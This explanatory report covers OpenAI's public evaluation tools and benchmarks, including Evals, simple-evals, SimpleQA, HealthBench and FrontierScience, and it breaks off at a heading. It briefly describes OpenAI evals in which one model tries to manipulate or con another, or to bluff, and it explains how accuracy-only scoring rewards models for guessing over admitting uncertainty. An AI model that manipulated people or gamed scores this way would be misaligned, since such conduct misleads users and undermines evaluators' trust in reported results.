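# OpenAI's public evaluation frameworks and benchmarks, from Evals to HealthBench

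## What an evaluation is and what OpenAI has released

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models, programs that write text in reply to text. Since March 2023 it has published software for testing such models and a growing number of test sets. The test sets cover short factual questions, programming jobs, machine-learning research, conversations about health, household errands and laboratory biology. Over the same years OpenAI kept its leading models and their training data closed. This report covers what outsiders can and cannot use these releases to check about the models and OpenAI's reported scores.

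An evaluation, or eval, is a set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a model's outputs. When many parties use the same evaluation to compare models, it becomes a benchmark.

### From one question to a score

Every evaluation has four parts: the tasks, the scaffold, the grader and the aggregation. The scaffold is the software around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, memory and retries. The grader decides whether an output passes, and the aggregation combines the grades into a publishable score. The worked example in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a test of short factual questions, can illustrate all four. The question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup.

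OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions that each had a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. For the football question, the agreed answer is Wout Weghorst. This is the reference answer, the one OpenAI considers correct, and it is as much a part of the task as the question the model receives.

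The tester then puts the question to a model. SimpleQA uses a minimal scaffold, and OpenAI ran its models without web browsing, so they had to answer from what they had retained from training. With browsing, the same question would test how well a model looks things up. The wording around a question also matters. OpenAI warns in the notes to *simple-evals*, a small library of test code it published in April 2024, that evals are sensitive to prompting and that prompts vary a good deal across published work. Some testers put solved examples before the question or tell the model that it is an expert programmer. OpenAI's library gives a plain instruction and lets the model reason step by step before it answers. The tester also has to choose settings, such as the level of effort for a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before replying).

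Suppose the model replies that Weghorst scored in the 83rd minute and again deep in stoppage time. A person can tell that this is right, but a program that requires an exact match would reject it because the reply contains more than the two words of the reference answer. A program that accepts any reply containing the name would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which is wrong. OpenAI instead used a model grader, a language model prompted to judge another model's output. The grader receives the reply and the reference answer and returns one of three verdicts. A reply is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge, so a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored fails. It is "not attempted" if it leaves out the full answer without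 contradicting it, for example by admitting ignorance or suggesting an online search.

The last step is to aggregate the verdicts. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the football question moves the final percentage by about 0.023 points. OpenAI calculates the share of replies that received each verdict. A good model has many correct replies and few incorrect ones, so a reader needs both figures. For example, a model that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest scores 50% correct, as does a model that answers half correctly and gets the other half wrong. Dividing correct replies by attempted ones instead gives the first model 100% and the second 50%.

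Scores also depend more on luck when a test has fewer tasks. If the tasks are independent draws and a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its measured score over n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, this is about 0.8 percentage points for the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, 5 points for 100 questions and 6.5 points for 60. A three-point gap between two models is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference on a test the size of SimpleQA, but very weak evidence on a test of 60 questions.

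### Kinds of grader

OpenAI's releases use graders of six kinds, and the choice depends mostly on how many different outputs could deserve a pass.

When only one short answer is correct, a program can grade it by comparing strings. In multiple-choice tests, the software usually searches the reply for the letter of the chosen option and checks it against the key. The OpenAI library includes one such test, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a footnote in the library's notes records a small change to the search pattern that extracts the answer. This kind of grading is repeatable and takes little computation, but it matches only the text of an answer, not its meaning.

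Programming tasks rarely have only one correct solution, so they are usually graded with a test suite, which runs the model's code and checks whether it behaves as required. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer both rely on such tests. Machine-learning work often has no natural pass mark, only better and worse results. MLE-bench, a benchmark of such work, compares a model's result with the leaderboards of human competitions to show where it would have ranked.

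Grading by a model with a reference answer suits questions that have one right answer but many ways of writing it. For example, FrontierScience, a science benchmark, has a chemistry question whose answer is a list of five molecular structures, and chemists can write the same structure in more than one way. OpenAI uses its model GPT-5 to judge such replies against the short reference answer, according to *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025).

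For essays and other open-ended work, OpenAI uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria against which a grader scores one answer. One FrontierScience task concerns phthalocyanines, a family of dyes with ring-shaped molecules. An answer earns a full point for explaining that the traditional synthesis forms the bridges of the ring all at once and so gives chemists little control over what attaches there. An answer that mentions limits of the synthesis without this detail earns half a point, and one that misses them earns nothing. The whole rubric totals ten points, and OpenAI counts a solution as correct at seven or more. This threshold is part of how scores are aggregated, so a model that earned 6.5 points on every task would score zero despite collecting 65% of the points.

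Human experts can also apply a rubric. OpenAI says that having an expert grade each FrontierScience response would be ideal but does not scale, so it designed the rubrics for a model to check. In its science and health releases, much of the experts' work has been writing the tasks and the criteria that a model grader then applies.

### The releases from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had published tests before Evals, including HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. The table below lists the main releases since then by date. A blank cell means that a detail is missing.

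| Date | Release | What it tests | Items | Grader | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Evals | Many subjects; a framework for running tests | A large collection of evals | Varies by eval | Code |
| April 2024 | simple-evals | Knowledge, mathematics, science, reading, code, health | 9 evals (by July 2025) | Varies by eval | Code |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in existing software | | Executed tests | |
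| October 2024 | SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 4,326 | Model with reference answer | All items and code |
| Between August 2024 and May 2025 | MLE-bench | Machine-learning work | | Competition leaderboard | |
| Between August 2024 and May 2025 | SWE-Lancer | Programming jobs | | Executed tests | Code |
| Between August 2024 and May 2025 | PaperBench | Machine-learning research | | | Code |
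| Between August 2024 and May 2025 | BrowseComp | Finding short answers on the web | | Reference answer | Code |
| May 2025 | HealthBench | Conversations about health | 5,000 | Rubric | Data set and code |
| 2025 | GDPval | Professional work in several industries | | | |
| December 2025 | FrontierScience | Physics, chemistry and biology | Over 700 | Model with reference answer or rubric | 160 items |
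| April 2026 | HealthBench Professional | Clinical tasks | | Rubric | |
| June 2026 | LifeSciBench | Life-science research | 750 | | Paper |
| July 2026 | GeneBench-Pro | Decisions based on biological data | 129 | | 10 items, with 50 planned for outside evaluators |
| September 2026 | MentalHealthBench | Conversations about mental health | 1,215 | Model with rubric | Open benchmark and paper |
| November 2026 | LifeVal | Everyday tasks | | Rubric | |
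| November 2026 | BioBasicsBench | Routine laboratory biology | 100 | | |

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has two tracks. Olympiad has questions at the level of the international school competitions in physics, chemistry and biology, and Research has open-ended problems that resemble parts of a doctoral scientist's work. OpenAI recruited 42 former olympiad medalists and national team coaches for the first track and 45 scientists for the second. Independent experts reviewed one another's tasks, and the writers discarded some that OpenAI's internal models had already solved. OpenAI released 100 Olympiad questions and 60 Research questions from a total of more than 700. It holds out the rest to track contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to the questions or answers it is later tested on.

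OpenAI's HealthBench moved from exam questions to simulated conversations in which the model has to answer the user's last message. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes it as an open-source data set. According to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI later released HealthBench Professional, for clinical work, alongside a version of its chatbot for medical staff.

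MentalHealthBench applies the same approach to conversations about relationships, everyday stress and caring for others, as well as emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed experts. *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, from the Spanish-language technology outlet Diario TI, gives more detail. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations involving adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, so a reply that gives good advice can still lose points for a harmful remark. OpenAI also gathered the views of 44 adults who had used AI for emotional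 support, but only on the non-acute conversations. It generated four responses per model and used its own GPT-5.6 Sol to grade them.

Biology has become a second cluster, with three releases in 2026. LifeSciBench covers seven research workflows, with tasks that include interpreting experimental data, forming hypotheses and proposing the next research step. Info Data's *OpenAI mette alla prova l’AI in biologia* (2026) reports that 173 scientists from biotechnology and pharmaceutical research helped develop it. GeneBench-Pro gives the model a synthetic data set, some experimental background and a decision to make, according to DoNews' *OpenAI推出GeneBench-Pro生物计算基准测试* (2026). The Chinese outlet labels this brief as machine-written, so its counts need some caution. BioBasicsBench covers more routine work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes tasks involving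 failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which laboratory staff handle every day.

GDPval covers work skills in fields such as manufacturing, government, finance and sales. LifeVal covers tasks from private life, and OpenAI's publication list, which dates it to 2 November 2026, gives finding childcare, managing finances and government paperwork as examples. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed around 4,000 people to build LifeVal. About 100 users with relevant experience then wrote down tasks, the personal context they would give a model, and the rubrics for judging the result. Someone proposing a financial-planning task, for instance, should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

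OpenAI gives outsiders quite different degrees of access to its evaluations. Anyone can obtain every SimpleQA question and reference answer, take the grading code from simple-evals, and run the test on any model that accepts text, including a competitor's. The same library holds reference code for BrowseComp and HealthBench, and a separate OpenAI repository, *Frontier Evals*, holds code for PaperBench and SWE-Lancer. Outsiders can also run 160 FrontierScience questions, but OpenAI keeps more than 540 others private. The ten sample problems from GeneBench-Pro show what its tasks look like but are far too few to reproduce a score on all 129. HeadTopics calls LifeVal an internal tool, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* also uses "internal" for GDPval v2, a follow-up with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. Outsiders can read the scores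 OpenAI reports on internal tests but cannot run the tests themselves.

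## The Evals framework and simple-evals

OpenAI has used the name "Evals" for two things. One is openai/evals, a GitHub repository of free software that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The other is a later product on OpenAI's developer platform, with a dashboard and storage for results, which OpenAI decided in 2026 to close. OpenAI also released simple-evals, a much smaller library with a narrower purpose.

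### Inside the repository

The repository combines a framework for running tests with a registry of the tests themselves. Each eval in the registry has a data file and a specification. The data file uses the JSONL format, and each line is one sample, or test item. A sample always has an "input", the prompt for the model. In the simplest evals it also has an "ideal", the reference answer or a list of acceptable ones. The data files are in a separate store for large files, so a user who downloads the repository has to fetch them with a second command.

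The specification is a short settings file in a format called YAML. For a test that asks a model to spot a malicious file on a Windows computer, it could look like this:

```
filepaths:
  id: filepaths.dev.v0
  metrics: [accuracy]
filepaths.dev.v0:
  class: evals.elsuite.basic.match:Match
  args:
    samples_jsonl: filepaths/samples.jsonl
```

The "class" line selects the code that scores the replies, and the last line gives the location of the samples. The name has three parts: the eval, the portion of the data ("dev" for development) and the version. In its guide to building evals, which the software company Spice AI reproduces, OpenAI tells authors to change the version whenever they change the test, because the same eval on the same model should always give similar results. OpenAI supplies several ready-made classes, called templates, which authors can use without programming.

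Evals calls the model through a completion function, any code that takes a prompt and returns text. A completion function can be a single model, a chain of several prompts or an agent with tools. Because it includes any scaffold around the model, two completion functions built on the same model can get different scores. Models on OpenAI's paid programming interface (API) work without further setup, and users can write completion functions for any other system.

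A user starts a test with `oaieval`, followed by a completion function and an eval. According to OpenAI's running instructions, the program runs ten samples at a time by default and restarts any that take longer than 40 seconds. A second command, `oaievalset`, runs a group of evals. After a crash, it can resume from the last eval it finished, but a single eval has to start again from the beginning.

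Each run saves a log on the user's machine. The first entry records the model, eval, data file, random seed and exact command. Another records the final score, and the rest contain the prompts, replies and verdicts for individual samples. Anyone with the log can therefore regrade every answer.

### One sample scored by string comparison

The file-path test was contributed in 2023. Its description appears among the commits (recorded changes) that the GitHub user Linmj-Judy carried over into *tasks and metrics for Biomedicine from lmj*, a proposed addition to a copy of the repository. In one sample, the model must pick the most malicious-looking of six file paths. Five belong to ordinary software, and the sixth is a program called chrome.exe in a folder of user data, an odd place for a web browser. The prompt ends with "Answer: C:\", so the model only has to supply the rest of the path. The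 reference answer is `Users\username\AppData\Roaming\chrome\chrome.exe`.

OpenAI's three basic templates differ in where they look for that text. If a is the model's reply and B is the list of reference answers, the rules are:

- Match passes the reply if a begins with some b in B.
- Includes passes it if a contains some b in B.
- FuzzyMatch passes it if a contains some b in B, or some b in B contains a.

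Under Match, a reply that starts with the reference path passes, even if an explanation follows. A reply that repeats "C:\" first fails, and so does one that opens with "The most suspicious path is", although both identify the right file. Includes would pass both, but it would also pass a reply that listed all six paths. Match therefore tests whether the model follows the format as well as whether it knows the answer.

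The framework then divides the number of passes by the number of samples. The contributor built 93 samples from 44 clean paths and 32 malicious ones, mixing one malicious path with 5, 10 or 20 clean ones in each sample. The contributor reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.3%, or 17 of the 93. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time if the three sizes were equally common, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did only somewhat better than chance.

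### One sample scored by a model

When a right answer can take many forms, an eval author can instead use one of OpenAI's model-graded templates. OpenAI demonstrates one in a walkthrough with spider-sql, an eval that tests whether a model can write SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The eval has 194 database questions from Spider, a public data set.

The model first receives a description of the database tables and a question, such as how many countries exist, and returns a query. The framework then writes a grading prompt that contains the question, a reference query labelled as the expert's, and the model's query labelled as the submission. The grader has to choose between "Correct" and "Incorrect". The framework looks for one of these words in the grader's reply and converts it into a number, 1 for "Correct" and 0 for "Incorrect". The score for the eval is the average:

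score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is the number for the verdict on sample i.

An author can permit other choices. A template called "fact", which compares a reply with a reference answer, has five. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a guide from a company that sells tools for language-model applications, lists them:

| Choice | Relation of the reply to the reference answer |
|---|---|
| A | A consistent subset of it |
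| B | A consistent superset of it |
| C | The same details |
| D | Disagreement |
| E | Differences that do not matter factually |

Portkey's guide reverses the direction of Match and Includes, but its account of these choices agrees with Promptfoo's *Factuality*, which documents a grader based on OpenAI's prompt. The five letters don't rank replies from best to worst. A reply in category A may be true but incomplete, so the eval's author has to decide whether it gets full, partial or no credit.

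The author also decides whether and when the grader writes out its reasoning. With the setting "cot_classify", the grader writes its reasoning before giving its choice. With "classify_cot", it writes the reasoning afterwards, and with "classify", it gives only its choice. A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can influence the choice only if it comes first. Portkey's guide recommends "cot_classify", and OpenAI uses it for spider-sql.

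In March 2024 OpenAI ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 of the SQL questions. The grader marked 20 queries correct, for a score of 0.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model listed in the log, so it graded its own answers, although OpenAI advises in the same walkthrough that a different model should do the grading.

Nobody ran the queries against a database, so the verdicts, including the five failures, rest on the grader's reading of the code. One failed query matched any form of government containing the word "Republic", while the reference query matched only the exact word, so the two could return different counts. Another used a single OR condition where the reference combined two lists, but both would return the same people. A third included an unnecessary table. OpenAI agrees that this query failed, but the extra table would not change the result as long as every document in the database has a matching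 template. The remaining two would also return the right result under ordinary assumptions about the data. If those last four queries were right and the 20 passes were sound, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 24 of 25 right, or 96%. OpenAI attributes several of the failures to minor differences in syntax and suggests model grading as a possible remedy, although a model had already graded this run.

The framework includes a way to catch such errors. OpenAI asked contributors of model-graded evals to add human labels with the correct verdicts. A companion test, called a meta-eval, then measures how often the grader agrees with those labels. According to OpenAI's guide, the rate should be close to 1.0.

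### Contributions and their terms

Outsiders could add an eval by opening a pull request, a proposal to change the files in a repository. They needed the right to upload their data, and had to place it and their grading logic under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the material as long as they keep the licence notice. OpenAI also reserved the right to use contributions in "future service improvements to our product", a phrase that doesn't mention training but is broad enough to cover it. The repository's introduction, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, adds that OpenAI's staff review submitted evals when they consider improvements to upcoming models. Contributors were therefore giving OpenAI tests for its models and possibly training data. If OpenAI trained a model on an eval, a higher score on that eval would be weak evidence of broader progress.

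OpenAI did not accept evals with custom code. Contributors could write their own grading prompts, but the scoring had to use an existing template. This excluded, for example, a new grader that executed SQL queries and compared the results. According to an early introduction to OpenAI's *Evals*, people who contributed high-quality evals could receive access to GPT-4 for a limited time in 2023, though the submission form included a notice that having an eval accepted did not guarantee access.

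According to the same form, which Linmj-Judy reproduces, an eval had to be one that GPT-4 failed, and OpenAI would probably reject any on which GPT-4 scored above 90%. Most contributors could not run GPT-4, so they tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and waited for OpenAI to check. OpenAI wanted tasks that a person could do and that exposed a consistent weakness in the model. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the registry a poor sample of what people ask models to do. GPT-4's average score on these tests would understate its general ability. A rival model of equal ability but with different weaknesses would score higher because the tests were not chosen to target its weaknesses. OpenAI later applied a similar filter to FrontierScience.

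From 10 April 2023, an eval needed at least 15 samples. For a model that succeeds half the time, the standard error on 15 independent samples is about 13 percentage points. An eval that small can reveal a glaring weakness, but it can't rank two similar models.

### What accumulated, and its condition

The contributed tests are varied and often specific. In one, the model has to continue famous Russian poems, and the contributor supplied five passages, each with the next line as the reference answer. Others cover jokes, malicious text and reading comprehension. OpenAI also adapted small parts of CoQA, an academic data set of conversational questions, to show how the same material works under different templates.

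OpenAI added more elaborate tests of its own, using the kind of code it would not accept from outsiders. Several involve more than one exchange. In Make Me Say, which tests persuasion, one model tries to steer another into saying a secret word that the first model must avoid using. In Make Me Pay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another. Bluff is a card game in which players can claim a better hand than they hold. Bugged Tools gives a model both working and faulty tools and tests whether it notices the faults. These tests have no reference answer. The result depends on how an opponent or a tool responds, so changing the opposing model changes the test.

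The repository's history suggests wide participation and little continuing maintenance. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 669 commits by 447 people, an average of 1.5 each. Its measure of how commits are distributed implies that the most active person made only 30. Most contributors therefore seem to have added one eval and left, and few of the people who knew a particular data set would have stayed to correct it. The repository had 145 open issues, and its code had last changed on 18 December 2024. Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Evals* gives 14 April 2026 as the date of the last update, but this is weak evidence of new work because GitHub's "updated" date can move without any change to the code. In the May 2025 data, that date was more than four months later than the last code change.

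OpenAI's own SQL walkthrough gives another reason to inspect an eval before relying on it. It recommends GPT-4 as a quick way to generate test questions and reference answers, and shows five pairs that GPT-4 produced about a database of cars. Two of the five have the same question, about the average horsepower of cars made in the United States. The reference query for that question matches car IDs to manufacturer IDs, which the database's listed keys do not connect. The walkthrough converts all five pairs into test samples without correcting them, so a model that wrote a correct query could fail because it disagreed with a faulty reference answer.

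The grading prompts have remained in use longer than many of the data sets. Promptfoo uses OpenAI's factuality prompt, and Braintrust says it adapted many of the evaluations in *Autoevals*, its rival grading library, from the project.

### simple-evals and the published scores

The registry was broad, but readers couldn't learn from it how OpenAI had obtained the headline scores in its model announcements. OpenAI published simple-evals to be transparent about those scores. Most of the library consists of established academic tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval. OpenAI accepted bug fixes, support for more models and new results, but no new evals. It said the library did not replace openai/evals.

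The code shows how OpenAI prompts the models, which is an important choice in an evaluation. The instructions are plain, ask the model to reason before answering, and are mostly zero-shot, meaning that they contain no solved examples. Testers began using solved examples with base models, which have learned only to continue text and may respond to a bare question by writing more questions. The examples show them what form an answer should take. A model trained to follow instructions needs them less. Reasoning first can also raise a score, since the model can work out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI considers plain prompts closer to ordinary use, and they also give testers fewer ways to tune the wording to favour a particular model. The exception in the library is DROP, a reading-comprehension test, for which OpenAI gives three solved examples.

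In the simple-evals results table, the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored 49.9, 53.1 and 46.0 on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The reasoning model o3 scored 78.6 at low effort and 83.4 at high effort. A GPQA score for either model is therefore incomplete without the version or effort setting. The table's MATH column combines results from two tests, because OpenAI switched to MATH-500, a different set of problems, for o1 and later models.

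Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable. OpenAI gives the prompt for its own non-reasoning models, a short system message telling the model it is a helpful assistant, but the table lists the prompt for Claude, Llama, Grok and Gemini as "unknown". On GPQA, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4 and the August version of GPT-4o scored 53.1, but some of that gap could come from the prompts. A fair comparison requires running both models with the same code, which the library makes possible.

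In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would no longer update simple-evals for new models or benchmark results, but would keep the reference code for HealthBench, BrowseComp and SimpleQA. By then some of the older tests were saturated, meaning that leading models scored too high for the tests to separate them. OpenAI said it believed this was true of DROP and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, for its newer models. Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped updating the public table of results for every test at once.

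OpenAI continued to publish test code elsewhere. In August 2025 it released a set of evals with its downloadable gpt-oss models, and Willison (2025), in *TIL*, described running one of them on a laptop in about three and a half hours. OpenAI also keeps separate instructions for each test in its Frontier Evals repository. However, outsiders lost simple-evals, the only place where OpenAI had listed its models' scores on the same tests alongside the prompts and settings.

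Outsiders are also losing any ordinary way to repeat the older scores in the table. According to the shutdown dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, 12 of the table's 17 OpenAI models will have left the API by the end of 2026, including GPT-4.5, o1, o3 and o4-mini. The test code will still run, but outsiders can't download these models.

### The hosted product and Promptfoo

The hosted Evals product did a similar job to the repository's framework, but on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Create eval* defines an evaluation in this product as a set of testing criteria and a description of the data. A developer described the task, ran it on test inputs through the dashboard or the API, and analysed the results. Microsoft, which offers graders through the same API on its Azure cloud service, lists four types: string comparison, text similarity, labels assigned by a model, and numerical scores given by a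 model. For a time, OpenAI directed readers of the repository's documentation to its hosted product.

It was mainly a tool for companies testing their own applications. A bank, for instance, could check whether a new model still sorted customer complaints correctly. The prompts and results stayed in the company's account with OpenAI, so the public learned little about OpenAI's models from this testing.

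On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement to buy Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI applications and checking them for security flaws. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue developing Promptfoo's open-source version. The purchase was subject to the usual closing conditions.

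Three months later, on 3 June, OpenAI announced that it would retire the hosted Evals product. Existing evals would become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. Both dates come from OpenAI's advance notices, and no later notice confirms that the shutdown took place.

OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo as the replacement. Promptfoo keeps a test in a configuration file that developers can store with their own code and run on their own machines, so it is closer to the original repository than to the hosted product. Under the migration guide, users rebuild their evals by hand, copying over the prompts, test cases and grading rules. OpenAI warns that similarity scores may differ between the two systems and that users should validate any rebuilt graders, especially model-based ones. A change in an application's score after the move therefore may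 not reflect a change in the application.

The shutdown notice covers the dashboard and the API but does not list the openai/evals repository. Anyone with a copy can keep using the code and data under the MIT licence, with any model for which they have a completion function. The command in OpenAI's SQL walkthrough will need a different model after GPT-3.5 Turbo's scheduled shutdown on 23 October 2026.

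## Short factual answers: SimpleQA and BrowseComp

SimpleQA and BrowseComp both consist of questions with one short answer, which makes replies easy to grade. SimpleQA tests what a model can recall without access to the web. BrowseComp, which followed in April 2025, tests whether a model with a search tool can track down a fact that is hard to find.

### Writing the SimpleQA questions

OpenAI's trainers often had to make a question more specific so that it had a single, lasting answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, because the answer could change in a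 later season. Trainers could not add "as of 2023" because OpenAI thought it would make the questions contrived.

The questions also had to be hard. The trainer saw four replies from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the work, all four came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one version with GPT-3.5 so that the set would include some questions easy enough to distinguish between smaller models.

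OpenAI used ChatGPT to check the draft questions for missing units, multiple possible answers and answers that could change, and sent faulty drafts back to the trainers. It dropped a question if its two trainers disagreed, or if the second trainer thought it had several possible answers or one that could change. The trainers' sources also had to come from at least two websites.

OpenAI then gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third trainer, whose answers matched the reference answers 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues examined the 56 mismatches. In 15 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in 13 the third trainer had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 resulted from faults in the questions. One question did not specify whether the distance between two cities was by road or by air. Another, about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared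 at an exhibition, had two correct answers, 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues estimate from these 28 cases that about 3% of the whole set is faulty.

This check catches an error only when the trainers disagree. If Wikipedia has a wrong date and all three trainers rely on it, nobody will notice. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

### The F-score

To rank models by a single number, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that a model got right and the share of its attempted questions that it got right. If a model gets c questions right and i wrong, and declines n, then

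F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Suppose a model attempts all 100 questions on a test and gets 40 right. It is correct on 40% of all questions and 40% of its attempts, so F = 40. Another model attempts 50 of the questions and gets 35 right. It is correct on 35% of all questions and 70% of its attempts, so F = 2 × 35 × 70 / (35 + 70) = 46.7. The second model ranks higher despite having five fewer correct answers because it gave 15 wrong answers, while the first gave 60.

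However, the penalty for a wrong answer is mild. A wrong answer counts twice in the F-score's denominator, and a declined question counts once. Wei and colleagues show that a model can therefore expect to gain by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, and they credit the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai for the observation. Guessing can help at lower confidence too. Compared with declining, a guess that is right with probability p adds an average of 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever p is greater than F/2. For the second model in the example, that threshold is about 23%. If that model guessed on the 50 questions it had declined and got 13 right, its F-score would rise from 46.7 to 48, while its wrong answers would rise from 15 to 52.

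Wei and colleagues also describe a score that closes this loophole. A correct answer earns one point, a declined question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. With a penalty of 1, the two models in the example would score −20 and +20. With a penalty of 9, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models OpenAI tested did so. The drawback is that someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

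The choice matters for the scores that OpenAI published at release:

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 |

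GPT-4o beats Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than nine points on correct answers but by less than four on the F-score. With a penalty of more than about 0.38 points per wrong answer, Claude would score higher. OpenAI included the Claude models partly to check that its filter had not produced questions that were hard only for its own models. The Claude models also scored low, which suggests that it had not, although the filter could still have put GPT-4o at some disadvantage.

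### Do models know what they know?

OpenAI also used SimpleQA to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one experiment, each model gave its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 75% of the questions where it gave 75% confidence. The OpenAI models were right more often when they gave higher percentages, but their accuracy was well below those percentages.

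In the other experiment, OpenAI asked a model each question 100 times, with a setting that lets its replies vary. The more often the model gave its most frequent answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched, so an answer that came up in 60 of 100 replies was right about 60% of the time. Repetition predicted this model's accuracy better than its stated confidence did, though a user would have to pay for 100 replies to measure it. On both measures, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

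### Scoring and hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) extends the point about guessing to evaluations in general. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and explains separately how they arise and why they survive later training.

They arise in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that has done this well assigns a probability to any statement, so one can also use it to sort true statements from false ones, by calling the more probable ones true. If it sorts badly, it must also produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

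err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and m is its error rate when it sorts an even mix of valid and false statements. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. m can be large for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that has barely seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

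Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common evaluations discourage it. When a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They looked at ten popular evaluations, including GPQA and the coding test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

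Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model that is right with probability p answers, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), and 9 at t = 0.9. They want established tests to adopt this rule because they expect the scores on existing leaderboards to outweigh any separate test of hallucination.

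OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, illustrates the problem with two models' results on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. SimpleQA's own summary score, the F-score, already corrects this particular ranking, since its formula gives gpt-5-thinking-mini about 30 and o4-mini about 24.

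The argument about incentives is sound, but it does not establish how much of the hallucination in actual models comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove what a model should do to maximise its score. They do not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. The two mini models also show that a developer can build a model that declines to answer half the questions even though most leaderboards still reward guessing.

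### SimpleQA Verified

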